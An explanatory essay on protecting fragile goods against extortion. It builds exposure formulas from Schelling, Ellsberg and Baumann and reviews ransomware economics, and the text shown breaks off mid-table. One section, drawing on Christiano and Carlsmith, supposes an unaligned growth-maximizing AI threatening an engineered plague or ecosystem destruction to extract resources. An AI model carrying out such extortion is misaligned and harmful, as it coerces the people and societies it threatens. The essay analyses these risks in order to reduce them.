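# Hardening, dispersing and backing up fragile things to reduce exposure to extortion

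## Why caring about fragile things gives others leverage

People who care about particular lives, places and objects give leverage to anyone able to destroy them. Stronger walls, scattered sites, spare capacity and stored copies can reduce that leverage, though not for everything that people value. Most of the evidence on how well these measures work comes from cybercrime, war, conservation and civil defence. AI safety researchers have suggested that people who own obedient AI and care about fragile things may face the same problem from rivals who care only about growth.

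A theft in London shows how someone can use people's care for a painting to make demands. On the night of 23 February 1974, a thief broke through a barred ground-floor window of Kenwood House, a museum in Hampstead, with a sledgehammer and stole Vermeer's *The Guitar Player*. Two days later a man telephoned the Guardian. According to AAP-Reuter's *Food for Grenada as 'ransom'*, a wire report from that week, he demanded 750,000 Australian dollars' worth of food for the people of Grenada within 14 days, and threatened to destroy the painting and carry out further raids if he didn't get it. British authorities immediately refused to pay any ransom. Essential Vermeer, a website about the painter, describes what followed. The Times of London received a strip of canvas cut from the picture's edge, with a typed note that accused capitalist society of valuing "its treasures more than humanity" and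 threatened to burn the painting on St Patrick's night. Both deadlines passed, and on 7 May the police found the painting propped against a gravestone in a City of London churchyard, damp but otherwise undamaged.

Who made the threats remains unclear. The authorities suspected Rose Dugdale, an IRA member, but never charged her with this theft. Foot (2025), in *50-year art theft mystery*, reports a different story from the nephew of David Knight, a London window cleaner with a criminal record. The nephew says that Knight took the painting, discovered that nobody can sell a picture that famous, and "thought he'd have some fun with it". If so, some of the political demands may have come from a joker or from strangers, although the strip of canvas suggests that at least one of the people writing to newspapers had the painting. Estimates of its value ran to 4.5 million dollars, but whoever took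 the painting could get nothing for it on the open market, so it was useful to them only because other people could not bear to lose it.

### Extortion, hostages and exposure

Extortion means demanding a concession by threatening to make the victim worse off than if the extortionist had never appeared. In trade, by contrast, each side expects to gain from dealing with the other. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, illustrates the difference with two characters. Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not care at all. Alice can therefore threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will spend on things he does not value. If Bob pays, he loses the resources, and if he refuses and she follows through, the animals suffer. Either way, he will probably think the world is worse than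 it would have been without Alice.

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling explains what a threat of harm needs in order to succeed. The threatener has to know what the victim treasures. The victim has to understand which behaviour will bring on the harm and believe that giving in will avert it, since a person facing certain death has no choice to make. The victim's pain must also matter less to the threatener than what the victim can hand over, because an enemy who simply enjoyed the pain would inflict it anyway. Brute force does not depend on these conditions. A bulldozer can push through traffic whatever the other drivers want, whereas a motorist who hogs the road relies on their wish to protect their cars and limbs. Schelling observes that a threat of pure damage "will not work against an unmanned vehicle".

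A fragile good is something that people value for itself and that is much easier to destroy than to make or restore. Schelling's preface to the same book, reprinted in Isegoria's *The power to hurt is a kind of bargaining power* (2026), gives the standard example of a house that takes several man-years to build and that a delinquent with a box of matches can burn in an hour. A house can be rebuilt, but *The Guitar Player* could not be replaced, even though a near-twin has belonged to a Philadelphia collection since 1917. English Heritage's *Vermeer Painting Side-by-Side with its 'Twin' for First Time* (2025), which announced an exhibition of the two together, lists differences that conservators found under the surface. The Philadelphia canvas has a dark brown ground layer where Kenwood's is pale grey-brown, and its painter used indigo, a cheap blue, where Vermeer used ultramarine. Scholars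 still argue about where it came from. If the Kenwood picture had been burned in 1974, the survival of the Philadelphia one would hardly have reduced the loss.

A hostage here means any person, place or thing that someone threatens to destroy in order to extract a concession. People are the clearest case. Schelling retells the story that Genghis Khan forced captive women, children and aged fathers to march ahead of his army, so that any city that resisted would kill them first. But a painting or a forest can also be a hostage if somebody on the other side cares about it.

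Exposure is the largest concession that a rational victim would make to avoid a given threat. It grows with the loss that the victim fears and with the chance that the extortionist will carry out the threat. The victim may concede less than this, or nothing. When a Vermeer was stolen from Kenwood House in 1974, the deputy leader of the Greater London Council, which owned the house, told the press: "I am not offering half-a-million to anybody." London paid nothing and got the painting back, but refusing was a serious risk because the painting had no substitute. Protection reduces what the victim stands to lose, which makes refusing less risky.

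### The strategy-stealing assumption

Threats of this kind matter to AI safety because of an argument about who will hold power in the long run. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers a case in which unaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers never intended, controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control the rest. Humans might then hope to end up directing about 99 percent of the universe's resources. Christiano takes the supporting argument from Jessica Taylor. If the humans split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and as good at acquiring influence, there are 100 equal players. By symmetry, each can expect 1 percent of the total, so the human groups together can expect 99 percent.

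The argument holds only if each human group can do as well as the AI. Christiano calls this the strategy-stealing assumption. It says that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if the humans can decide later how to use it, which they need because they do not yet know what they want in the long run. The name comes from game theory, where a player "steals" a strategy by using one that the opponent could have used. In a July 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares a utilitarian with an AI that wants only paperclips. Both gather resources in exactly the same way until the end, when the AI builds paperclips and the utilitarian builds something worth having.

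Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He worries most that people may not learn to align AI at all. Two of the others, which he calls human fragility and value-sensitive bargaining, involve threats, and both could persist even if alignment succeeded.

Human fragility starts from the fact that an AI aligned with humans will probably want to keep them alive. People prefer to live, and they may also have to survive in order to work out what they want and tell their AI. An AI that cares only about paperclips has no such commitment. It can gain ground by threatening to release an engineered plague or to wreck the ecosystems on which people depend, and the aligned AI cannot send back a mirror image of that threat, because its opponent has no population to bury. (Christiano considers storing people and reviving them later a workable last resort, and thinks it almost certain that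 nobody will need it.)

Carlsmith remarks that good values may "need to protect the frail biological humans" and that this is a unique vulnerability. A distinction he draws elsewhere in the talk shows why better AI does not remove it. When a parent hires a security guard to protect the children, the guard supplies the labour, the parent's values direct it, and the children are what the parent values. AI can replace the guard with something far stronger that serves the parent's wishes faithfully, but the children are as easy to hurt as before. The rivals who trouble Carlsmith most have what he calls "locust-like" values. They want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, so they have no equivalent of the children for others to threaten.

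A growth maximizer does have things it needs, though, as Christiano points out against his own argument. Values that exist in machines rely on a great deal of complex infrastructure, which may be a greater or lesser liability than humanity's reliance on ecosystems. A growth maximizer is not quite Schelling's unmanned vehicle, since an opponent can threaten to cut off its power or its supply of chips. It is hard to say how much this reduces its advantage. The growth maximizer values a power station for its output, so it can recover from losing one by rebuilding, while a family or an old forest can't be replaced. People who count on aligned AI for their defence also need chips and electricity, in addition to the fragile things they care about. On the other hand, an attack on infrastructure could be ruinous for a growth maximizer in a close race because of the delay. Christiano does not say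 which liability is larger, but the answer probably depends on how fast each side could rebuild.

Value-sensitive bargaining does not require one side to be more fragile than the other. Suppose that agents with values X make up 99 percent of the world and agents with values Y make up 1 percent. The Y-agents may be able to threaten to destroy the world unless the two sides split it evenly, and Christiano says the X-agents cannot copy this strategy. The likely reason is that the Y-agents would risk their 1 percent to get 50, while the X-agents would have to risk 99 percent to gain the last 1. A small group of X-agents would also gain nothing by threatening the rest, who would have spent the resources on the same ends anyway. The minority's advantage here is that it has so little to lose. Christiano has no firm view on how severe the problem is, though he "could imagine it being a big deal".

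Lukas Finnveden, commenting on the post, pointed out that Taylor's proof fails because it requires a zero-sum game, in which the players fight over a fixed total. A threat to destroy things changes the total. Each of the 100 players might still get an equal share of whatever survived, by symmetry, but some would care more than others about what was destroyed.

Another commenter, Rohin Shah, agreed that a united humanity with aligned AI and 99 percent of resources would probably keep its position. He was less sure how the world would get there, because he usually worried about scenarios in which alignment fails and unaligned systems take most of the resources. Christiano concludes that the assumption is not really true but is a good enough approximation to act on while studying its failures. He adds that a large majority can stop a minority instead of copying it.

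### When threats get carried out

A threat that works does no direct damage, because the victim gives in and the extortionist has no reason to follow through. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that extortion is still much more dangerous than a mere transfer of resources, since some threats will fail and some of the people who made them will carry them out. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the same work, describes how a group could modify itself, or bind itself by a commitment, so that it will produce what others regard as bad unless they pay. The commitment makes the threat more believable, but it also prevents the group from backing down when the victim refuses.

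Carrying out even a small share of threats could destroy most of the future's value if bads weigh more heavily than goods. Forethought gives several reasons they might. Some moral views give suffering more weight than happiness. Others put an upper limit on how much good a world can contain but no comparable limit on how much bad. It may also be an empirical fact that some bads take far fewer resources to produce than any good that would make up for them, as in Schelling's example of the matches but on a larger scale.

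Suppose, for illustration, that a unit of resources spent on carrying out threats does 20 times as much harm as a unit spent well does good, and that 4 percent of all resources go to carrying them out. The other 96 percent produce 0.96 units of value and the threats subtract 0.80, leaving 0.16, about a sixth of what was possible. At 5 percent, the total falls below zero. If the harm per unit only equaled the good, spending 4 percent on threats would leave 0.92, which most people would accept without much complaint.

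The argument is strong for someone who accepts the premise about bads and fairly weak for someone who does not. Forethought goes through the moral views one at a time and reaches a similar verdict, finding that most of them are sensitive to threats being carried out. The essay does not estimate how many threats people would carry out, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that they have not studied the subject closely. They note that little public writing exists, partly because learning about threats can make them more likely. They also worry that people with the best values may be the least willing to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources to those who are willing, even if no threat is carried out.

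Their argument covers threats to create new harm, such as Alice's threat to be cruel to animals, as well as threats to destroy what already exists. Shelters and spare copies mainly help against threats of destruction.

### Ways to reduce exposure

Protecting fragile goods requires less agreement than stopping extortionists from operating. An owner can often start alone, though this brings some disadvantage in any race against a rival with nothing to protect. Christiano's majority could stop extortionists by force of numbers. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require substantial constraint on growth maximizers, but says the necessary top-down control frightens him. Forethought doubts that every party would agree to a legal system that reliably prevents threats, or that such a system would stay stable.

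Hardening makes a target more difficult to hit or more likely to survive a hit. The steel bars at Kenwood House were an example, though they failed against a sledgehammer. Dispersal spreads people or things over many sites so that one attack reaches only some of them. Redundancy is spare capacity that keeps a service running after some of its parts are gone. A second alarm line by another route might have done this when the thief cut Kenwood's telephone wires. A backup is a stored copy from which the owner can restore a lost original, or at least its function. A replica is a reconstruction of an object or building that stands in for the original. Reserves set aside land, living populations or stocks of seed, out of reach of whatever threatens the rest. Dispersal, redundancy and backup all rely on the copies or parts failing separately. Their most common weakness is common-cause failure, in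 which one event destroys several copies or parts that their owners thought were independent.

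## How much a threat can extract and what protection changes

A formula for exposure separates the parts of a threat that the victim can change from the parts that only the extortionist controls. Suppose someone demands a concession worth D and threatens to destroy something if the victim refuses. A victim who complies loses D for certain, while the loss from refusing is uncertain because the extortionist may be bluffing, the attack may fail, and the victim may be able to restore some of what a successful attack destroys.

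Four quantities describe the gamble. Let q be the chance that the extortionist launches the attack after a refusal, and s the chance that a launched attack gets through. L is the full loss if the victim never gets anything back, and u is the share of that loss that the victim cannot restore. An attack that gets through costs the victim u × L. A launched attack therefore costs s × u × L on average, and a refusal costs q × s × u × L on average. A victim who wants to keep the average loss as small as possible refuses whenever

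D > q × s × u × L

and pays when the demand is lower. The right-hand side is the victim's exposure.

Suppose the full loss is 1,000, the extortionist is as likely as not to follow through (q = 0.5), an attack gets through four times in five (s = 0.8), and nothing can be restored (u = 1). Exposure is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 × 1,000, or 400. Hardening that halves s reduces exposure to 200. Without hardening, a backup that lets the owner recover nine tenths of the loss cuts u to 0.1 and exposure to 40. With both measures, exposure is 20.

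Because the terms multiply, each measure is worth less once the other is in place. Hardening reduces exposure by 200 without a backup but by only 20 with one. The backup reduces it by 360 on its own and by 180 after hardening. An owner who expected a demand close to the full exposure would therefore spend 100 on hardening if it were the only protection available, but should not if a working backup already existed.

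That advice depends on the backup working. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that whatever destroys the original also destroys the copy, the common-cause failure described earlier. u rises from 0.1 to 0.28 (a fifth of 1 plus four fifths of 0.1), and exposure rises from 40 to 112. Hardening now removes 56, nearly three times as much as before. So part of the reason to add a second kind of protection is that the first may be weaker than expected.

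The other protective measures fit into the same formula. Spare capacity and replicas lower u because they restore some of what mattered. A replica of a burned building may restore its use and appearance but not its age, so u falls, but not close to zero. Dispersal reduces the L that one attack can reach. If the owner spreads the 1,000 evenly over ten sites and the extortionist can hit only one, exposure is 40 again. An extortionist who can strike all ten causes the same average loss as before, 400, but if the attacks succeed or fail independently, the chance of losing everything after a launch drops from 0.8 to about 0.11.

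### Critical risk

Solving the inequality for q gives the critical risk, the probability of follow-through at which paying and refusing are equally good:

critical risk = D / (s × u × L)

Paying is cheaper on average if the victim thinks the extortionist is more likely than this to carry out the threat. The table below applies this threshold to a demand of 100.

| Protection | s | u | Exposure when q = 0.5 | Critical risk when D = 100 |
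|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 1 | 400 | 0.125 |
| Hardening | 0.4 | 1 | 200 | 0.25 |
| Backup | 0.8 | 0.1 | 40 | 1.25 |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.1 | 20 | 2.5 |

An unprotected victim should pay 100 if the chance that the extortionist will carry out the threat is more than one in eight. With the backup in place, the critical risk is above 1, so even a certain attack would not make paying 100 worthwhile. An extortionist who is certain to attack if refused could still extract smaller payments, up to 80 from a victim with only the backup and up to 40 from a victim with both measures.

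This way of analysing threats goes back to Daniel Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), the reprint of a lecture from March 1959. Ellsberg drew up a table of payoffs in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can accept the outcome or punish. *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, by the mathematician Bill Casselman, retells the case that opened the lectures. In December 1958 a woman passed a New York bank teller a note saying that the glass in front of her held acid, which she would throw in his face, and that two men with her would make sure somebody got shot. The teller handed over 3,420 dollars. Casselman sets the damage to the teller at 0 if he resists and she does nothing, 20 if he complies, and 100 if he resists and she carries out the threat. The critical risk, meaning the probability of punishment above which he does better to comply,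 is then 20/100, or one in five.

*The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960) uses the term "critical risk" for a choice between waiting and launching a nuclear attack. Striking first brings an outcome that the attacker can estimate in advance, while waiting brings peace unless the other side strikes. Ellsberg's formula for the critical risk is the value of peace minus the value of striking first, divided by the value of peace minus the value of suffering the enemy's first strike. If peace is worth 100, striking first 80 and suffering a first strike 0, the critical risk is 0.2, the same as for the teller. Paying an extortionist corresponds to striking first, because each is a certain loss that a person accepts to avoid the chance of a worse one.

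Ellsberg used the formula to argue for protecting weapons. Submarines, aircraft kept in the air, and hardened or mobile missiles would leave a Soviet first strike with little to gain, so the Soviet Union would prefer to wait unless it was very sure an American attack was coming. These measures can also make a Soviet first strike less disastrous for the United States, which raises the American critical risk. Hardening and backups raise the critical risk of an extortion victim in the same way, by making an attack less damaging. Ellsberg thought unprotected missiles at fixed sites in Europe would give both sides more reason to shoot first, because the missiles would hardly survive a surprise attack and would be useful mainly for launching one.

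He also cared about the size of the gap between waiting and striking, since a wide gap leaves a margin for mistaken estimates, sudden changes and impulsive decisions. A victim of extortion benefits in the same way from a wide gap between the demand and the exposure. An owner facing a demand of 100 with an exposure of 90 should refuse, but a small error about the strength of the vault could make paying the better choice. With an exposure of 20, the owner could badly misjudge the vault and still be right to refuse.

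The blackmail lecture is mostly about a problem extortionists face: carrying out a threat usually leaves them worse off, so the threat looks implausible. Ellsberg says the threatener can make a binding commitment, put up something they would forfeit by backing down, leave the victim unsure what a rational threatener would do, or appear (or be) irrational. All four remedies raise q, the probability the victim assigns to the threat being carried out. Protection doesn't change q but makes it matter less. After the Kenwood House theft, the authorities had to guess who was threatening them and how seriously. Owners who can restore what they would lose don't have to answer such questions.

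### Alice, Bob and what the threat costs to carry out

The exposure formula gives how much a victim would concede, but not whether the threat is worth making. Tobias Baumann, who writes about risks of suffering on a very large scale, considers the extortionist's side in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*. In his example, a different Alice and Bob own 10,000 dollars each and value every dollar equally. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and cost her 500 dollars to press. She threatens to press it unless he sends her 1,000 dollars.

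Baumann describes the situation with three ratios:

- The gain ratio divides what Alice gains if Bob pays by what she loses if she has to press the button. It is 1,000/500, or 2. (The page prints a minus sign in front of its first version of this formula, but the ratio is positive.)
- The payment ratio divides what paying costs Bob by how much worse off he would be if he refused and she pressed the button. It is 1,000/9,000, or 0.11.
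- The harm ratio divides the damage to Bob by the cost to Alice. It is 10,000/500, or 20.

His rule of thumb is that extortion works well only if the gain and harm ratios are above 1 and the payment ratio is below 1. Alice's threat easily meets all three conditions.

Two of these ratios can be converted into probabilities. If Alice always presses the button after a refusal, a gain ratio of 2 means that she gains on average as long as Bob pays more than one time in three. Dividing the payment ratio by one plus itself gives the critical risk, which here is 0.1, or Bob's 1,000-dollar payment divided by his 10,000-dollar loss. A payment ratio below 1 therefore means that the critical risk is below one half.

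Suppose that Bob can recover 80 percent of whatever the button destroys. His loss if Alice presses it falls to 2,000 dollars, so refusing leaves him only 1,000 worse off than paying would. The payment ratio rises from 0.11 to 1 and the harm ratio falls from 20 to 4. The gain ratio is still 2, because nothing has changed for Alice as long as she can hope that Bob will pay. Bob should now refuse unless he thinks there is at least a 50 percent chance that she will press the button. If he can recover 95 percent, he loses at most 500 dollars by refusing and 1,000 by paying, so refusing is better even if he is certain that she will press it. The payment ratio is then minus 2, which is meaningless as a measure of temptation.

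Alice could change her demand. Baumann does not settle how an extortionist would choose the amount, but his rule of thumb gives a rough answer. The gain ratio is above 1 only if she demands more than the 500 dollars the button costs her, and the payment ratio is below 1 only if she demands less than half of Bob's loss. If Bob can recover nothing, any demand between 500 and 5,000 dollars meets both conditions. If he can recover 80 percent, the range shrinks to between 500 and 1,000 dollars. If he can recover 90 percent, his loss is 1,000 dollars, half of that is 500, and no demand meets both conditions.

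At that point the harm ratio is 2, still above the threshold of 1. Any threat that meets the other two conditions must have a harm ratio above 2, so the third condition never rules out a threat by itself. Baumann's example of a bad harm ratio is a button that would destroy all of Alice's money as well as Bob's, but that button also has a gain ratio of only 0.1. The harm ratio is more useful as a goal for the owner, because an extortionist probably has no demand worth making if the worst loss is less than about twice what it costs them to inflict.

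This target is much harder to reach when destruction is cheap. If pressing the button cost Alice 5 dollars, Bob would have to be able to recover 99.9 percent of his money to close the range. If he could recover only 80 percent, she could still demand anything from 5 to 1,000 dollars. Most fragile goods are cheap to destroy, which suggests that protection will more often reduce the demands on their owners than end them. Hardening can help in two ways, by lowering s and by raising the attacker's costs.

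### Denial and punishment

Strategists call this kind of protection deterrence by denial, which means convincing an opponent that an attack would fail to bring the hoped-for gain. In a January 1959 research monograph, the political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished it from deterrence by punishment, which means threatening to make the opponent suffer after an attack. His *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) developed a theory of how deterring an attack relates to defending against one.

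In *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, Yamashita compares deterrence by punishment with deterrence by denial. Punishment threatens great damage, but the punisher may fear retaliation and is generally unlikely to inflict it. An attacker also finds that damage hard to estimate. Denial imposes less damage, but it is more likely to take effect and easier to calculate. Snyder warned that no one can draw an absolutely sharp line between the two.

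Yamashita also gives the political scientist Alexander George's condition for successful deterrence. Deterrence is likely to hold when p × (C + R) is greater than (1 − p) × B, where p is the probability of retaliation, C the cost of attacking, R the damage the attacker expects in return and B the benefit of the attack. Suppose the benefit is 100 and attacking costs 10. A punishment of 1,000 with a 5 percent chance of happening fails to deter, because the left side is 50.5 and the right side is 95. A punishment of 100 with a 60 percent chance succeeds, because the left side is 66 and the right side is 40.

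In extortion, the attacker's benefit is the concession, which can be no larger than the victim's exposure. If backups reduce the benefit in this example from 100 to 20, the right-hand side falls from 95 to 19, and the unlikely punishment of 1,000 becomes enough to deter the attacker. Protection and punishment can therefore support each other. An army denies an invader territory by stopping the invasion, whereas an owner with a complete backup can deny an extortionist payment even if the attack physically succeeds.

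A counterthreat is the simplest form of punishment, and *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann's companion post, gives an example with the same Alice and Bob. Bob now has his own button, which destroys 2,000 dollars of Alice's money and 1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it in response to her attack, carrying out her threat costs her 2,500 dollars and him 11,000. The figures below compare this with the two backups, keeping Alice's demand at 1,000 dollars.

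| Bob's position | His loss if Alice attacks | Gain ratio | Payment ratio | Harm ratio | His critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | $10,000 | 2 | 0.11 | 20 | 0.1 |
| 80 percent recoverable | $2,000 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 95 percent recoverable | $500 | 2 | Refusing costs less than paying | 1 | Above 1 |
| Counterthreat | $11,000 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.09 |

The counterthreat makes Alice's gamble much worse, and she may well never make her demand. But if she does, Bob has slightly more reason to give in than he would with no protection, because carrying out his counterthreat would hurt him too. A backup gives him more reason to refuse and reduces his loss if she attacks. Punishment also requires something that the opponent minds losing, and a growth maximizer has less of this than people do. Denial depends on the opponent's values only in that the opponent has to want the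 concession.

Denial can be the best choice even for an owner who weighs its full cost. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models a defender who can pay to make a system less vulnerable and an attacker who then decides how much effort to put into breaking in. Depending on conditions, the defender's best policy is to do nothing, to reduce vulnerability part of the way, or to go "all in", which means reducing it until the attacker makes no effort. Going all in is best in a wider range of cases as the defender's potential loss rises relative to the attacker's gain, and in every case of practical interest when that ratio is large enough.

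That result seems encouraging for fragile goods, since a painting or a village is usually worth far more to the people who love it than to an attacker. It only partly applies to extortion, because an extortionist's gain, unlike a thief's, depends on how much the owner cares. Protection lowers the extortionist's gain as well as the chance of success, which is why *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation* (2021) counts redundant backups among the factors that make an organisation less attractive to attack. However, the extortionist may turn to somebody else.

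### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that value is linear, so that losing half of something is half as bad as losing all of it, and a sure loss of 400 is as bad as a 40 percent chance of losing 1,000. Few people see large losses this way. A hospital that could survive losing 400 but not 1,000 would pay more than 400 to avoid that 40 percent chance. Ellsberg accounted for attitudes to risk by measuring outcomes in utilities, numbers chosen to reflect how a person ranks gambles. The critical risk is correct in those units, but the owner has to know what the units are.

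Multiplying by u can also understate the benefit of dispersal and backups, which do most to prevent a total loss. The tenth of a collection or population that survives may be worth far more than a tenth of the whole. For example, a person who keeps one breeding pair out of a thousand has lost nearly all of the animals but not the species.

People may also judge losses from a reference point instead of adding up what they have left, which is how prospect theory, a psychological account of choice, describes decisions. According to *The Sensitivity of Critical Risk Values to Small Changes* (2008), deterrence models built on this theory can be so sensitive to their inputs that a very small change in how someone values the status quo determines whether a challenger makes a threat. The critical risks calculated from these models should therefore not be treated as precise.

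The formula also treats each threat as the only one, but paying may encourage others, so giving in can cost much more than the demand. If an unprotected victim who pays 100 can expect two more demands of the same size and pays those too, the cost is 300 and the critical risk rises from 0.125 to 0.375. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* makes this point about a government that many terrorists might target, which has reason to resist even at great cost. When one extortionist faces many victims, carrying out a threat against the first frightens the rest, so q is likely to be high. Baumann's companion post also considers several extortionists who outbid each other with ever larger threats against the same person. Since the victim cannot satisfy them all, refusing becomes more attractive, but it also becomes more likely that one of them will attack.

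q is not always a fixed number either. *Kidnapping Model* (2017) extends a game by the economist Reinhard Selten in which the kidnapper may kill the hostage in anger, and is more likely to do so the further the family's offer falls short of the demand. The family pays only if the hostage survives, so a higher offer makes a killing less likely but costs more if the hostage lives. The family does best to meet a small demand in full, offer part of a mid-sized one, and offer nothing against a very large one. The kidnapper therefore does best to ask for the most that the family would pay in full. A better chance that the police will catch the kidnapper raises this demand, because the family is more likely to get its money back and so is willing to pay more. In the simpler exposure formula, a one-in-five chance of recovering the payment would raise the largest demand that the unprotected victim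 should accept from 400 to 500.

So far the extortionist has known what the victim stands to lose. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* describes a coercer who wants the largest possible concession but runs a greater risk of war with each increase in the demand. Suppose an extortionist knows only that the victim's exposure lies between 0 and 400, with every value equally likely. If we ignore the cost of attacking, the most profitable demand is 200, and half of all victims will refuse it. Uncertainty is therefore one reason rational people end up carrying out threats.

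It also matters whether the extortionist knows about the protection. An owner whose exposure is secretly 40 will refuse the demand for 200, and may suffer an attack that the extortionist would not have threatened had they known about the backup. Baumann suggests that people could hide or misrepresent what they value, so that extortionists cannot find the most effective threat. These points suggest that an owner should be vague about what is precious and open about how well it is protected. The two are hard to combine, because a strong vault is a sign that there is something valuable inside.

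The hardest cases are goods for which no finite L seems right. Many people would say that no payment could make up for the death of their child or the extinction of a species. If L is infinite, exposure is infinite for any q, s and u above zero, and the formula implies conceding everything to anyone who might conceivably be serious. Hardly anybody behaves like that. Parents drive their children to school, and museums hang irreplaceable paintings where visitors can walk up to them. This may mean that L is finite but very large.

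Paying may also put priceless things at risk by encouraging the next kidnapper, in which case the victim can measure both sides in lives. If paying for one hostage leads on average to 0.2 further deaths, and an attack on the hostage would succeed four times in five, the critical risk is 0.2/0.8, or one in four. This comparison works only where giving in endangers other lives. When the demand is for money or territory alone, and the victim would give up anything, the largest concession the victim might make is everything they have. Halving s does not reduce that limit, although it still halves the chance that an attack will kill the hostage.

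## Data backups and the evidence from ransomware

Computer data is easier to protect than a painting or a person, because a copy of a file does everything the original did. Researchers also have more evidence about data than about any other kind of hostage. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts files, scrambling them so that nobody can read them without a secret key. The attackers then offer to sell the victim the key. Ransomware became prominent in 2013 with CryptoLocker, whose operators collected ransoms in Bitcoin. Since then police forces, negotiators and security companies have recorded how thousands of victims responded, and often whether they had backups.

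### How an attack unfolds

Early ransomware attackers struck indiscriminately and charged every victim the same small ransom. Those who target large organizations work more slowly and usually get in by tricking an employee or using a stolen password. *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey commissioned by the security company Sophos, covered 2,158 organizations hit in the previous year. Half traced the attack to a malicious or phishing email.

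Once inside, the attackers spend days or weeks extending their access from one machine to the rest of the network. In 2019 intruders went unnoticed for an average of 43 days, according to *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation*. The attackers look for the backups, and many also copy confidential files to their own servers. They start encrypting only when they have enough access to damage the backups too. They then leave a note with instructions for contacting them, and negotiations begin.

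Attackers who have stolen a victim's files may know a lot about what the victim can afford. *Inside LockBit* (2025) studies a group whose affiliates carried out attacks with its software. The group's negotiation chats show that affiliates searched the stolen files to judge how much to ask for, and several reminded victims that their insurance contracts would cover the cost. Owners will find it hard to hide what they value from extortionists who are reading their files.

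With ransomware, unlike most threats, the attackers do the damage before they make the demand. The victim only has to guess whether buying the key is cheaper than recovering without it, not whether the attackers will carry out a threat.

### A model of backups and ransoms

Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *On the Economics of Ransomware*, built what they believe is the first game-theoretic model of this choice. Its players are one attacker and many organizations in two groups, such as hospitals and universities. In the first stage, each organization chooses its backup effort b, which mostly means how often it makes copies. The attacker chooses how much effort to spend on each group and what ransom r to demand. In the second stage, the attack infects some organizations, and each of those decides whether to pay.

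L is the cost of losing data permanently in an attack. Frequent backups leave less unsaved work to lose, so the model divides this cost by b. A victim that refuses to pay loses L/b and a victim that pays loses r. It therefore pays only if

r ≤ L/b

If L is 100,000 and b is 4, the victim will pay at most 25,000. Tripling the backup effort to 12 reduces the maximum to about 8,300. In the exposure formula, 1/b corresponds to u, the share of the loss that the victim cannot restore, while q and s are both 1 because the attack has already succeeded.

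The attacker cannot always charge every victim its maximum. Suppose an attack infects 50 universities that would pay up to 25,000 and 50 hospitals that would pay up to 40,000. A single demand of 25,000 brings in 2.5 million, while a demand of 40,000 brings in only 2 million because the universities refuse, so the attacker chooses the lower price. If the hospitals would pay 60,000, the higher price earns 3 million, and the universities lose their data because the demand exceeds what they would pay. This is one reason attackers moved from fixed fees to individual negotiation.

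A low ransom leaves victims with too little protection. Organizations already make some backups because disks fail and people delete things by mistake. In the paper's example, each unit of backup effort costs 1, ordinary failures cost 5/b when an organization makes b units of effort, and organizations count future losses at nine tenths of their value. An organization that ignores ransomware therefore minimizes b + 4.5/b by choosing b = √4.5, or about 2.1.

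Suppose a ransomware attack infects half of all organizations, and each victim would lose data worth 5/b. An organization that intends to refuse the ransom now has more to lose, so its best effort rises to √6.75, about 2.6. An organization that intends to pay loses the ransom, r, however many backups it has. If the ransom is below about 1.9 (5 divided by 2.6), paying is always better, and organizations back up exactly as much as they would without ransomware. If the ransom is above about 2.4, they make the larger effort. In between, they choose whichever plan costs less overall. An extortionist who keeps the ransom low therefore gives victims no reason to back up more.

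Backups can also deter an attacker from attacking anyone. In a numerical example with 100 organizations, Laszka and colleagues varied the cost of backups and computed what each side would do. When a unit of backup effort costs less than 0.5, organizations back up so much for their own benefit that ransoms would not cover the attacker's expenses, so the attacker does not attack. Between 0.5 and 1, each organization does better by cutting back on backups, and attacks resume, although all the organizations would be better off if together they kept up enough backups to deter the attacker. Above 1, deterring every attack costs the group more than it is worth, but organizations still back up less than would be best for all of them.

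The reason is that an attack costs each victim 10 in interrupted business, twice the full value of the lost data, whether or not the victim pays the ransom. More backups reduce this loss only if they deter attacks. When there are a hundred organizations, each pays the whole cost of its extra backups but hardly affects the attacker's decision. Short-sightedness makes the shortfall worse but isn't the only cause, because the shortfall remained when the researchers assumed that organizations gave future losses their full weight.

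How far payments would have to fall before attackers gave up depends on their costs. In *Winning the Ransomware Lottery*, Galinkin (2021) put the cost of an attack at 4,200 dollars and the average payment at between about 170,000 and 312,000 dollars. He assumed that 54 percent of attacks encrypt any data, so an attacker would break even if between 2.5 and 4.6 percent of victims with encrypted data paid. He expects that many would quit earlier, once they could earn as much in an ordinary programming job. His cost estimate covers bought tools and access but not weeks of skilled work inside a company's network, so the break-even rate for targeted attacks is probably higher. Even so, ransomware could remain profitable after a large fall in payments.

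### Which victims pay

The most useful evidence comes from the Netherlands. In *Ransomware Economics*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues combined attacks that companies reported to the Dutch police between 2019 and 2022 with the files of an incident-response company, which helps victims contain attacks and recover. They found 481 successful attacks. They could establish whether the victim paid in 430 of them, and 121 victims (28 percent) did. The median payment was 35,000 euros and the average was 431,000. They also knew the state of the backups in 391 of these cases.

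| State of the victim's backups | Victims | Paid | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backups | 104 | 28 | 27% |
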